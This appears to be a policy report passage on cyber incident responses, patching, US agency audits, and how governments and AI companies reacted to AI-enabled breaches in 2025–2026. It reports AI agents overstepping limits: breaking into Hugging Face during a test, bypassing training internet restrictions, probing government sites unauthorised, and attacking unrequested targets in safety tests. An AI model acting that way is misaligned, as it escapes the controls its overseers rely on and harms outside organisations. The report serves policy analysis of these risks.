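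Companies differed far more than industries did in how quickly they patched. Among companies with over 1,000 machines, the fastest patched 90% of them in under 10 days, while the slowest took 500 days. Most of the ten fastest were in finance and insurance, but the fastest was in hotels, restaurants and leisure, and the slowest was in capital markets. Governments often respond to an attack with a rule for one industry. Such a rule would therefore cover some companies that already patch quickly and miss some of the slowest.

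Some governments have begun to set legal deadlines for patching a short list of severe flaws. *Speedrunning the Maze* studies one large organisation with such deadlines, using nine interviews and seven years of the organisation's records, which cover 81 security advisories and 944 flaws. Comparing such records with those for similar flaws without a deadline would suggest how much the deadline itself speeds up patching.

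### Audits of US agencies

President Biden's executive order of May 2021 gave federal agencies until that November to adopt encryption and multi-factor authentication. An audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, shows uneven progress. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026* (2026) reports that by March 2026, 314 of 336 IRS systems, or 93%, had logins designed to resist phishing. But buying delays had pushed the agency's target for encrypting stored data from fiscal year 2024 to fiscal year 2027, more than five years after the order.

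The auditors also sampled seven IRS systems and found that six had critical flaws still unfixed after the 30 days allowed. Monitoring had improved. By July 2026, 16 of 413 systems holding sensitive data were failing to send their activity records to the security team, down from 53 of 389 a year earlier. The IRS disputed the auditors' ratings of part of its monitoring programme. One agency can't represent the whole government, but its results suggest that a new login method is easier to introduce than new equipment.

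A wider audit examined the security of email, documents and other cloud services that agencies rent from technology companies. After the SolarWinds breach, CISA developed standard settings for these services, and in December 2024 it ordered civilian agencies to adopt them by June 2025. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and that 78 still had not complied in February 2026.

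Agencies had already missed easier deadlines. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* (2026) notes that 40 agencies failed to list all their cloud services on time and 53 failed to install the required checking tools. CISA's help included more than 80 outreach sessions and direct support for 17 organisations, and it also reported late agencies to the White House budget office. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) inspector general concluded that CISA has no legal power to force agencies to comply.

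These figures probably make the agencies look worse than they were, since an agency that had adopted all but one of the required settings counted as non-compliant. The inspector general also wrote that compliance had not improved by February 2026, although the number of fully compliant agencies had risen from 14 to 24. Some agencies still lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, almost five years after the president ordered it.

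Agencies have made more progress in listing the connected devices they own, such as sensors and building controls, which they can't patch if they don't know about them. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that 15 of 22 agencies had a basic inventory by September 2026, up from three in December 2024, though all 22 should have had one by September 2024. The housing department's new tracking system found more than 160 devices that its old system had missed. A 2020 law required GAO to check progress three times. These audits may have helped, though agencies might have caught up without them.

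The 2021 order also aimed to make government contractors share information about breaches. The government proposed two rules on contractors' security and incident reporting in 2023. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026), neither was final by July 2026, more than five years after the order.

### Pipelines and insurers

In July 2022, TSA rewrote the second security directive it had issued after the Colonial Pipeline attack, following complaints from pipeline companies that it was too rigid. The new version told companies what results to achieve and gave them more freedom in how to achieve them. TSA renewed the directives each year through 2024, and that November it proposed a permanent rule. The directives lasted through these changes, but this history provides little evidence about whether they prevented attacks.

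Insurers reacted to NotPetya by trying to limit their payouts. Some refused claims, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Lloyd's later told insurers in its market to exclude major state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies, starting in March 2023. Such exclusions protect insurers, but they improve security only if companies respond to the loss of cover by spending more on defence. Refusing to cover companies without multi-factor authentication gives them a more direct reason to improve their security.

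### What became of the American measures

Several of the best-known American responses have stalled, lapsed or disappeared.

| Measure | Adopted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing law | December 2015 | In force until 11 December, after two lapses |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | May 2021 | Disbanded in January 2025 |
| Incident-reporting law | March 2022 | Rule under White House review at last report |
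| Telecoms security ruling | January 2025 | Withdrawn in November 2025 |

CISA published its proposed incident-reporting rule in April 2024. The rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) cites the many public comments and CISA's wish to simplify the rule as reasons for delay. A gap in DHS funding also postponed public meetings from the spring until June.

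CISA sent the rule for its last major review on 1 October 2026, and National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027, more than five and a half years after the Colonial attack. The extra time may produce a better rule, since more than 1,200 people took part in the June meetings. But officials had to deal with the AI-enabled attacks of 2026 without the reports Congress had voted to give them.

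The Cyber Safety Review Board lasted less than four years from the order that created it. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon. The dismissals stopped an inquiry that might have shown which defences failed and whether the planned remedies would have worked. Murray, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Melbourne, called the move risky in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*. The government has apparently not revived the board.

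The Federal Communications Commission's ruling that telecoms companies must secure their networks lasted ten months. In November 2025, after a change of leadership, the commission voted two to one to withdraw it. The commission did not need Congress's approval to adopt the ruling or to withdraw it. The majority argued that the ruling misread the 1994 law behind it and that voluntary cooperation with the companies worked better.

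CISA has lost around 1,000 workers, and *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) describes a bill from House Democrats that would make the agency assess what staff it needs. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was also missing from public discussion of the new task force. Meanwhile, the agency's workload has grown because it has to finish the reporting rule, help agencies meet its directives and then process reports from hundreds of thousands of organisations.

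### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. Congress gave it a ten-year limit. It expired on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress restored it on 12 November until 30 January 2026 (Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015*, 2025). It then lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February (Brown, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026).

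Congress has since extended the law to 11 December. A longer renewal has been held up by disputes over issues other than whether sharing information improves security. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House passed a defence bill that would keep the law in force through 2035. Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version in July because of the bill's cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has separately held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

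There is little evidence on whether the law improved security. Brown, whose law firm advises telecoms companies, credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon and points to the FBI's praise for cooperation with industry. But companies might have cooperated without the law. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the law's lapse in 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may have assumed that Congress would soon restore their protection, so a permanent end to the law could do more harm than the six-week lapse.

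The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for the free system that CISA built under the law. Members use it to automatically exchange technical signs of attacks, such as suspicious internet addresses.

| Year | Participating organisations | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
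| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one security company. It supplied more than 4 million items to each of the system's two main collections, so everyone else together contributed about 2 million at most. The collapse in 2022 happened because a single federal partner that had shared roughly 9 million items stopped taking part. These totals therefore reflect the activity of one or two large members more than cooperation across the economy.

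The totals also don't show how many attacks the system prevented. When the inspector general asked 135 participants about its effectiveness, only 10 replied. Those interviewed found it useful, but satisfied members may have been more likely to answer. GAO has also criticised CISA for not assessing the methods it uses to share threat information with critical infrastructure. Congress is now debating whether to keep the ten-year-old law without a good measure of its effect on attacks.

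### Why attention fades

Operators pay for security, but other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose new equipment would cost a hospital £300,000 a year and cut its yearly risk of a crippling attack from 3% to 1%. An attack would cost the hospital £5 million and cost patients, suppliers and neighbouring hospitals another £20 million. The equipment would save the hospital an expected £100,000 a year, so the hospital has no financial reason to buy it. Including everyone else's losses raises the expected saving to £500,000 a year, which makes the purchase worthwhile overall.

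Politicians face a similar problem, because voters can't see an attack that didn't happen. Moira Bergin, the Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee, said lawmakers like constituents to see what their money buys. "It is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses," she said, according to MeriTalk. She blamed the country's present trouble partly on years of postponed spending. A disaster makes the benefit of security easier to imagine, but that effect fades while the need for spending continues.

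Patching can also cause problems that people notice immediately. Experts cited in Infostart's *Kínos lépésre kényszerült a Fehér Ház* (2026), a Hungarian news report, thought hurried patches had probably contributed to the November outages. Customers blame a bank when a hurried patch takes down its payment system, but few people find out when the same patch stops a theft. Delaying a patch to test it may be sensible, especially where an interruption could hurt someone.

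Old equipment makes that choice harder. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a paper on why organisations delay updates, explains that manufacturers sometimes stop issuing them, and that someone other than the user may be responsible for updating a product. Medical devices are particularly difficult to update. Tools for tracking patches can also give conflicting results about whether a machine has one. The paper suggests that worries about interrupting hospital services may have contributed to the weaknesses WannaCry exposed, though it found no record of the actual reason.

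Some of these obstacles have little to do with fading attention. A hospital that still worries about WannaCry may own a scanner that runs only on old software. The hospital could replace the scanner if it had a larger budget, but a new reporting duty would not help it do so.

### Reforms that lasted

Other countries copied the emergency response team created after the Morris worm of 1988. National teams now routinely help victims and warn of new threats. They cost little compared with replacing old equipment, and they have regular work between disasters. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no steady flow of requests, and an administration that saw no need for it could dismiss its members without immediately disrupting anyone's business.

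Routine software updates have probably done more to protect ordinary users than any of the laws discussed here. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through Windows computers. Two months later, Microsoft began releasing patches on a fixed monthly schedule. In 2004, it turned on a firewall by default in Windows XP and pressed users to accept automatic updates.

Major worms then became rare, as Halstead and Righetti's list shows, even though the number of computers grew enormously. Hobbyists had probably not lost interest in causing destruction, so this is unusually good evidence that defences reduced a particular kind of attack. It still isn't a controlled comparison, because over the same years criminals found more profitable work than releasing worms and email filters improved.

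Automatic updates avoid many of the problems that weaken other reforms. Microsoft does the work for hundreds of millions of users, who benefit even if they don't remember the attack that prompted the change. The company also has an incentive to continue, since frequent worms would damage its business. No legislature has to renew the updates, and turning them off takes more effort than leaving them on.

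Hospitals and water utilities can't always use the same method, because an automatic restart at the wrong moment could stop a treatment or a pump. For them, a lasting improvement may depend on when they replace their equipment, because a buyer can require the manufacturer to supply patches for a machine's whole working life. That requirement is much easier to negotiate before the purchase than afterward.

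## How have governments and companies responded to the AI incidents?

Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 spying campaign in November 2025. Over the next 13 months, American politicians and AI companies responded to it and to later incidents mostly with letters, investigations and voluntary promises. The US government also ran programmes to make computers harder to attack, but it had started several of them before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026.

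The responses fall into five kinds: statements, investigations (including hearings), voluntary commitments, legally binding rules, and work to harden systems against attack. Some responses belong to more than one kind. For example, a president can order agencies to set up a testing scheme that is voluntary for AI companies.

### A letter and a hearing after GTG-1002

On 2 December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan (Democrat) and Joni Ernst (Republican) wrote to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, whose office coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. MeriTalk reports that they asked when Anthropic had told the government about the campaign, which agencies were investigating, and whether the spies had got into any federal agency or contractor. They requested answers by 9 January.

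The senators wrote that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the operation "without any human involvement". That goes further than Anthropic's disputed estimate, which covered only the tactical work.

Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 17 December, with witnesses from Anthropic and Google. According to the official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, opened by saying, "This is not about slowing innovation." Shri Thanedar, a senior Democrat, criticised President Trump for allowing Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China and asked for a ten-year extension of the 2015 information-sharing law. The cybersecurity industry already wanted that extension. As Kingdon's theory would predict, people used the incident to argue again for proposals they already had.

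### Restricted models and the orders of June 2026

In the first half of 2026, officials and companies reacted more to what new AI models could do than to what attackers had done with them. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Ogles said at a House hearing that roughly 50 large companies received the model instead, so that they could find and fix flaws before America's adversaries found them (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

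The restricted release was both a voluntary commitment and hardening work. It gave defenders a head start, but only until somebody else built a comparable model or released one without safeguards. Large companies also tend to have good security teams already. A small hospital would benefit only if one of the 50 fixed software the hospital used and the hospital then installed the patch.

On 2 June, Trump ordered three departments to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' hacking abilities. He also ordered them to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to frontier models.

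The same month, the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, too late for the LEAP panel's forecasters to consider. This was the period's most forceful action against a particular AI product. It applied to models already released, so it set no general limit on what developers could build next.

Trump also signed Executive Order 14412 in June to prepare for computers that can break today's encryption. Blaze Media's *'Critical'* (2026) quotes the order's two aims, which are to move federal systems to new encryption standards and to help operators of critical infrastructure do the same. The order therefore requires agencies to make the change and offers private companies help with it.

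By mid-July, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and fixing software flaws that AI discovers. Hale (2026) reported on it in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, so the disclosure can't have prompted the launch.

### Investigations after the Hugging Face breach

In early August, House subcommittee leaders and state attorneys general sent OpenAI the first demands for information about the Hugging Face breach. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened his own inquiry into the breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

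It is less clear whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was responding to the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, though the breach may still have changed what the investigators asked about.

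On 16 September, ten members of the House, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked their leaders to pass legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that they cited the Hugging Face attack and urged Congress to "respond swiftly and effectively to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

People who hope for a warning shot have almost exactly this reaction in mind. But it came from ten members, about 2% of the House, and some of them needed little persuading. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, for instance, had led a House task force on AI in 2024. The breach gave them a stronger argument, but their letter is weak evidence that the breach won over sceptics.

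Republican leaders had rejected the idea a few days earlier. On 13 September, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it. Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

### Pauses in training

AI companies changed their own practices before legislators changed any law. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

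Both companies had reason to worry about their own systems, because models from each had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI had also warned on 7 August that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking. The August pause may therefore have been a response to Astra's abilities as well as to the breach.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) connects the wider pause with the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press connects it with incidents over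 the summer in which agents probed US government websites without OpenAI's authorisation.

OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

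The pauses are the best evidence that a small loss-of-control incident can change how companies develop AI, because they slowed the companies down and no law required them. But outsiders have to trust the companies' accounts of what stopped and for how long. The August pauses were also brief. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

### Calls to slow down and the White House accord

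On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside AI companies.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it develops AI.
3. Governments cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Three days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

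Coordination is the difficult step because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others. Letting in outside evaluators requires much less sacrifice, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it first.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company among the accord's terms. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

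The accord came only 15 days after Trump rejected any guardrail other than himself, so the pressure on him evidently had some effect. That pressure included the breach, OpenAI's new pause, the executives' own warnings and polls showing that most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. Nobody can say which mattered most. The accord also let him respond without giving up his opposition to regulation, and on the day he signed it he promised never to "stifle" AI.

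The accord's usefulness will depend largely on the auditors. A company that chooses its own auditor and keeps the results private would reveal very little. If auditors publish their findings, legislators and customers could compare the companies, even without a law.

### The Super Intelligence task force

In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, usually described as a task force. Asianet Newsable reported that the force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement at its first meeting that month. The president's science and technology council, led by David Sacks, would separately study AI risks with help from Nobel laureates and other experts.

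The task force met again on 12 November. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reports that members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. They also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical services to reveal attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. CNA says the Hugging Face breach put pressure on the administration. It also reports that AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose later escapes, and sometimes did so only because independent researchers had discovered them.

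Reporting standards would be a sensible response to late disclosure, but by November the task force had only discussed them. The government was also looking for ways to encourage infrastructure companies to report attacks while the 2022 law that would require this still lacked a final rule.

Experts told Geller that leaving out CISA could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators. CISA already works with the utilities and hospitals that would have to act on the task force's advice, although intelligence officials may know more about foreign hackers.

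### Requests for a national hardening effort

Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton on 17 November. Their letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, cites the PHP flaws, the unauthorised agents at American banks, the Japanese breaches and the Qwen model's attempted connection to China, but doesn't mention Hugging Face.

The senators proposed a "national cyber defense grand challenge" in which government, companies and researchers would use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software. They wanted participants to demonstrate a shorter time between the discovery of a critical flaw and effective protection against it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would develop independent ways to measure this. The senators also asked that new defences reach banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses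 as well as the largest technology companies.

Cantwell and Rounds' other priority is more closely related to loss of control. They warned that AI agents used for defence could exceed their instructions, hide unauthorised activity or add dangerous code to software. They want NIST to set standards for secure test environments, limits on what agents can access, and continuous monitoring. Such standards would have been relevant to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test environment. But the standards are meant for agents that defend computers, so a developer could follow them and still train a much more capable model for other purposes without any new restriction.

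On 25 November, the White House announced a broader plan in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The plan would place federal cybersecurity teams under two national security councils and hire more staff, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. The announcement gave no completion date for the reorganisation, and it included programmes that were already running, such as Gold Eagle.

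### The encryption statements of 2 December

A week later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement, published by the NSA. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies asked industry to work with the government to upgrade the country's digital systems quickly.

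The main upgrade they want is post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. These experimental machines could solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the change the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They promised to help organisations upgrade but gave no deadline, budget or target. Several of them sell cloud services that customers would have to upgrade, so they have a commercial interest as well as relevant expertise.

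Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on the mathematics behind some of the new encryption. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that the company described a theoretical attack and said the attack had no practical consequences for today's security. Independent cryptographers found that it would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computing than the best known attacks. Anthropic still said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics behind two common post-quantum methods. Organisations may therefore have to change their encryption again, which is a reason to buy systems whose encryption they can easily replace.

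The official warnings on 2 December differed in tone, and a reader who saw only one could easily have got the wrong impression. In separate advice, the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). A threat can be significant without being immediate, especially since spies can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though experts still advised businesses to move quickly.

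According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA's detailed advice was mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors. Hospitals and water companies could follow the advice, but it didn't require them to.

### Responses outside the United States

The European Union had more binding AI rules than the United States, but it had adopted them before these incidents. Its AI Act dates from 2024, and the powers to enforce its rules for developers of general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The law postponing them took effect on 27 July, 11 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the EU had agreed to the delay before the disclosure.

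The UK government's September update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, but its concern was human rights in general, not the summer's cyber incidents.

The British government's AI Security Institute produced useful evidence about loss of control by testing a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets it had not been asked to attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version has those safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

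The heads of Australia's and the UK's cybersecurity agencies also issued a "call to action" with their counterparts in the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The NSA dates it to 22 June, more than three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In October, Australian agencies took some of their websites offline to fix the PHP flaws.

China introduced rules in July for AI services that imitate people, a different problem from hacking. In late September, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked a target in the other and the target's government suspected a deliberate operation, but it doesn't oblige either government to control its developers.

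Japan planned a "cyber rescue team" in response to its wave of breaches, some of which involved AI. The planned team resembles the emergency response team that the United States created after the Morris worm.

### Which responses did the incidents cause?

The table lists the main American steps in rough order and the evidence that connects each one to an incident.

| Date | Step | Kind | Link to an AI incident |
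|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Hassan and Ernst's letter | Investigation | Cites GTG-1002 |
| December 2025 | House hearing | Investigation | Followed GTG-1002 but also covered other subjects |
| First half of 2026 | Restricted release of Mythos | Voluntary commitment and hardening | Response to the model's abilities |
| June 2026 | Order on measuring AI's hacking abilities | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | Response to models' abilities |
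| June 2026 | Suspension of foreign access to two models | Binding rule | None established |
| June 2026 | Encryption order | Binding on agencies, hardening | Preparation for future codebreaking |
| July 2026 | Gold Eagle | Hardening | Launched before Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| Confirmed September 2026 | FTC investigation | Investigation | Reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach |
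| August 2026 | Demands from Congress and the states | Investigation | Response to Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's first pauses | Voluntary commitment | Followed breaches by their own models |
| September 2026 | Letter from ten House members | Statement | Cites Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's broader pause | Voluntary commitment | Followed further unauthorised acts by its agents |
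| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Hugging Face was one of several pressures |
| October to November 2026 | Task force's work on reporting | Discussion only | Hugging Face was a source of pressure |
| November 2026 | Cantwell and Rounds's letter | Statement | Cites four other developments |
| November 2026 | White House cybersecurity plan | Hardening | Followed the outages, but included older programmes |
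| December 2026 | Encryption statements | Statement | Cite discoveries by AI companies, not an attack |

All three binding steps in the table date from June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The responses most clearly caused by incidents are investigations, statements and voluntary pauses by companies. This fits how slowly new legislation followed earlier cyber incidents.

It is too early to conclude that Congress will never respond. By 2 December, only 139 days had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Congress took 312 days to pass its incident-reporting law after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The lack of a quick order from the administration is more telling, because it had suspended foreign access to a model in June and so could restrict one when it wanted to. After the breach, it chose a voluntary accord.

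Incidents could also have effects that a table can't show. GTG-1002 may have made officials more willing to sign the June orders, even if nobody cited it. But AI models improved so much in 2026 that the administration would probably have had to address their hacking abilities even without a famous attack.

### How much is binding?

The federal government imposes very few binding requirements on AI developers. The accord is unenforceable, developers give the government early access to models voluntarily, and investigators can demand records but can't create new safety rules by doing so. Agencies have more requirements to meet, which cover testing and encryption.

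States have gone further. California adopted a frontier AI law in September 2025, two months before Anthropic announced GTG-1002. New York had finalised its RAISE Act by April 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish their approach to safety and report serious incidents. They are the most relevant binding rules in the United States, and legislators wrote both before the Hugging Face breach.

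Companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Six months later, it paused some training anyway. A written promise is therefore an unreliable guide to what a company will do, though customers and regulators can hold a company to a promise still in force.

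### How much hardening can anyone show?

There is good evidence that people are finding and fixing many more flaws. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the security company Qualys in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026).

A patch protects only the computers on which somebody installs it, and companies often take months to do so. Most flaws also do little harm. CNA cites a count of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The true number of exploited flaws is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, but a large number of patches can still overstate the gain in security.

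Fast patching can also disrupt systems. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that officials had publicly tied only one of the November outages, the failure of an NSA network, to a flaw found with AI. Clayton said the NSA had been installing patches for that flaw. The clearest example of a federal agency quickly fixing an AI-discovered flaw therefore also involved a network failure. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to have similar trouble upgrading old systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

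The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has lost roughly 1,000 workers and has begun to rebuild its staff. The White House says that the agency has added more than 200 people in essential roles and expects over 400 more in the coming months. Even if they all arrive, the new staff would replace only about 60% of the workers lost. Mother Jones reports that in the spring the administration also proposed cutting CISA's programmes by $700 million. When a House member asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether the staff cuts had been a mistake, he did not answer directly.

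Hiring people and releasing patches are inputs to security. The number of patches already shows that developers are working faster, but not whether attackers are succeeding less often. Cantwell and Rounds proposed measuring the time from discovering a critical flaw to being protected from it, which would be much more informative, particularly if NIST published the figure separately for hospitals, utilities and small companies.

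### The next Congress

Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027, which will remove one obstacle to AI legislation. Speaker Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach a vote, and Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies. A bill would still have to pass the Senate, and would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

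At a December panel, Moira Bergin described House Democrats' plans to hire more cybersecurity staff, and Rocky Campione, a former technology chief at the Department of Energy, called for a fund that would quickly pay agencies to try out AI defences, according to MeriTalk. Speakers from OpenAI, Comcast and other organisations discussed catastrophic risk from AI at another panel that week. That panel's experts urged AI developers and infrastructure operators to cooperate more closely, according to *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026).

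Measures to add cybersecurity money and staff look the easiest to pass, because the White House is already hiring and Democrats want it to hire more. Rules for AI developers have some Republican support, as the letter from the ten House members showed, but the president would be an obstacle because he has repeatedly promised not to slow AI down.

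## Would a response to a cyberattack reduce the risk from advanced AI?

After an AI-enabled cyberattack, a government could make computer systems more secure, restrict the misuse of AI, or constrain the development of more capable AI. These measures differ greatly in how much they would reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

Securing computer systems limits the damage that escaped AI agents can do, because it leaves them fewer flaws to exploit. It can also prevent some escapes if it covers developers' own test environments. But it doesn't stop a developer from training agents that ignore their restrictions, and more capable agents may find flaws that today's tools miss.

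Restricting misuse means, for example, training models to refuse harmful requests and banning customers who make them. This would have done little about the Hugging Face breach, which began when OpenAI asked its own models to hack as part of a test. Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle*, a French news report, explains that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards to see everything the models could do. Safeguards on other models then hindered Hugging Face's response. The company used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the break-in because closed Western models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and so could not help.

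Constraining development means limiting what companies train, or setting conditions they must meet before training or using a more capable model. This response costs AI companies the most, but it addresses loss of control most directly because it affects how capable AI systems are when something goes wrong and how much time researchers have to make them safe.

Whether a response would reduce the risk depends on details such as when evaluations are required. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). An evaluation required only before public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

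### Blame and the demand for defensive AI

When criminals or a foreign state use AI in an attack, people can blame the attackers instead of the AI's developer. Even people who do blame AI may decide that defenders need more of it. After spies used Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic argued that it should keep developing AI models despite the scale of the misuse, because the abilities the spies had exploited also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It noted that its investigators had used Claude to analyse the campaign.

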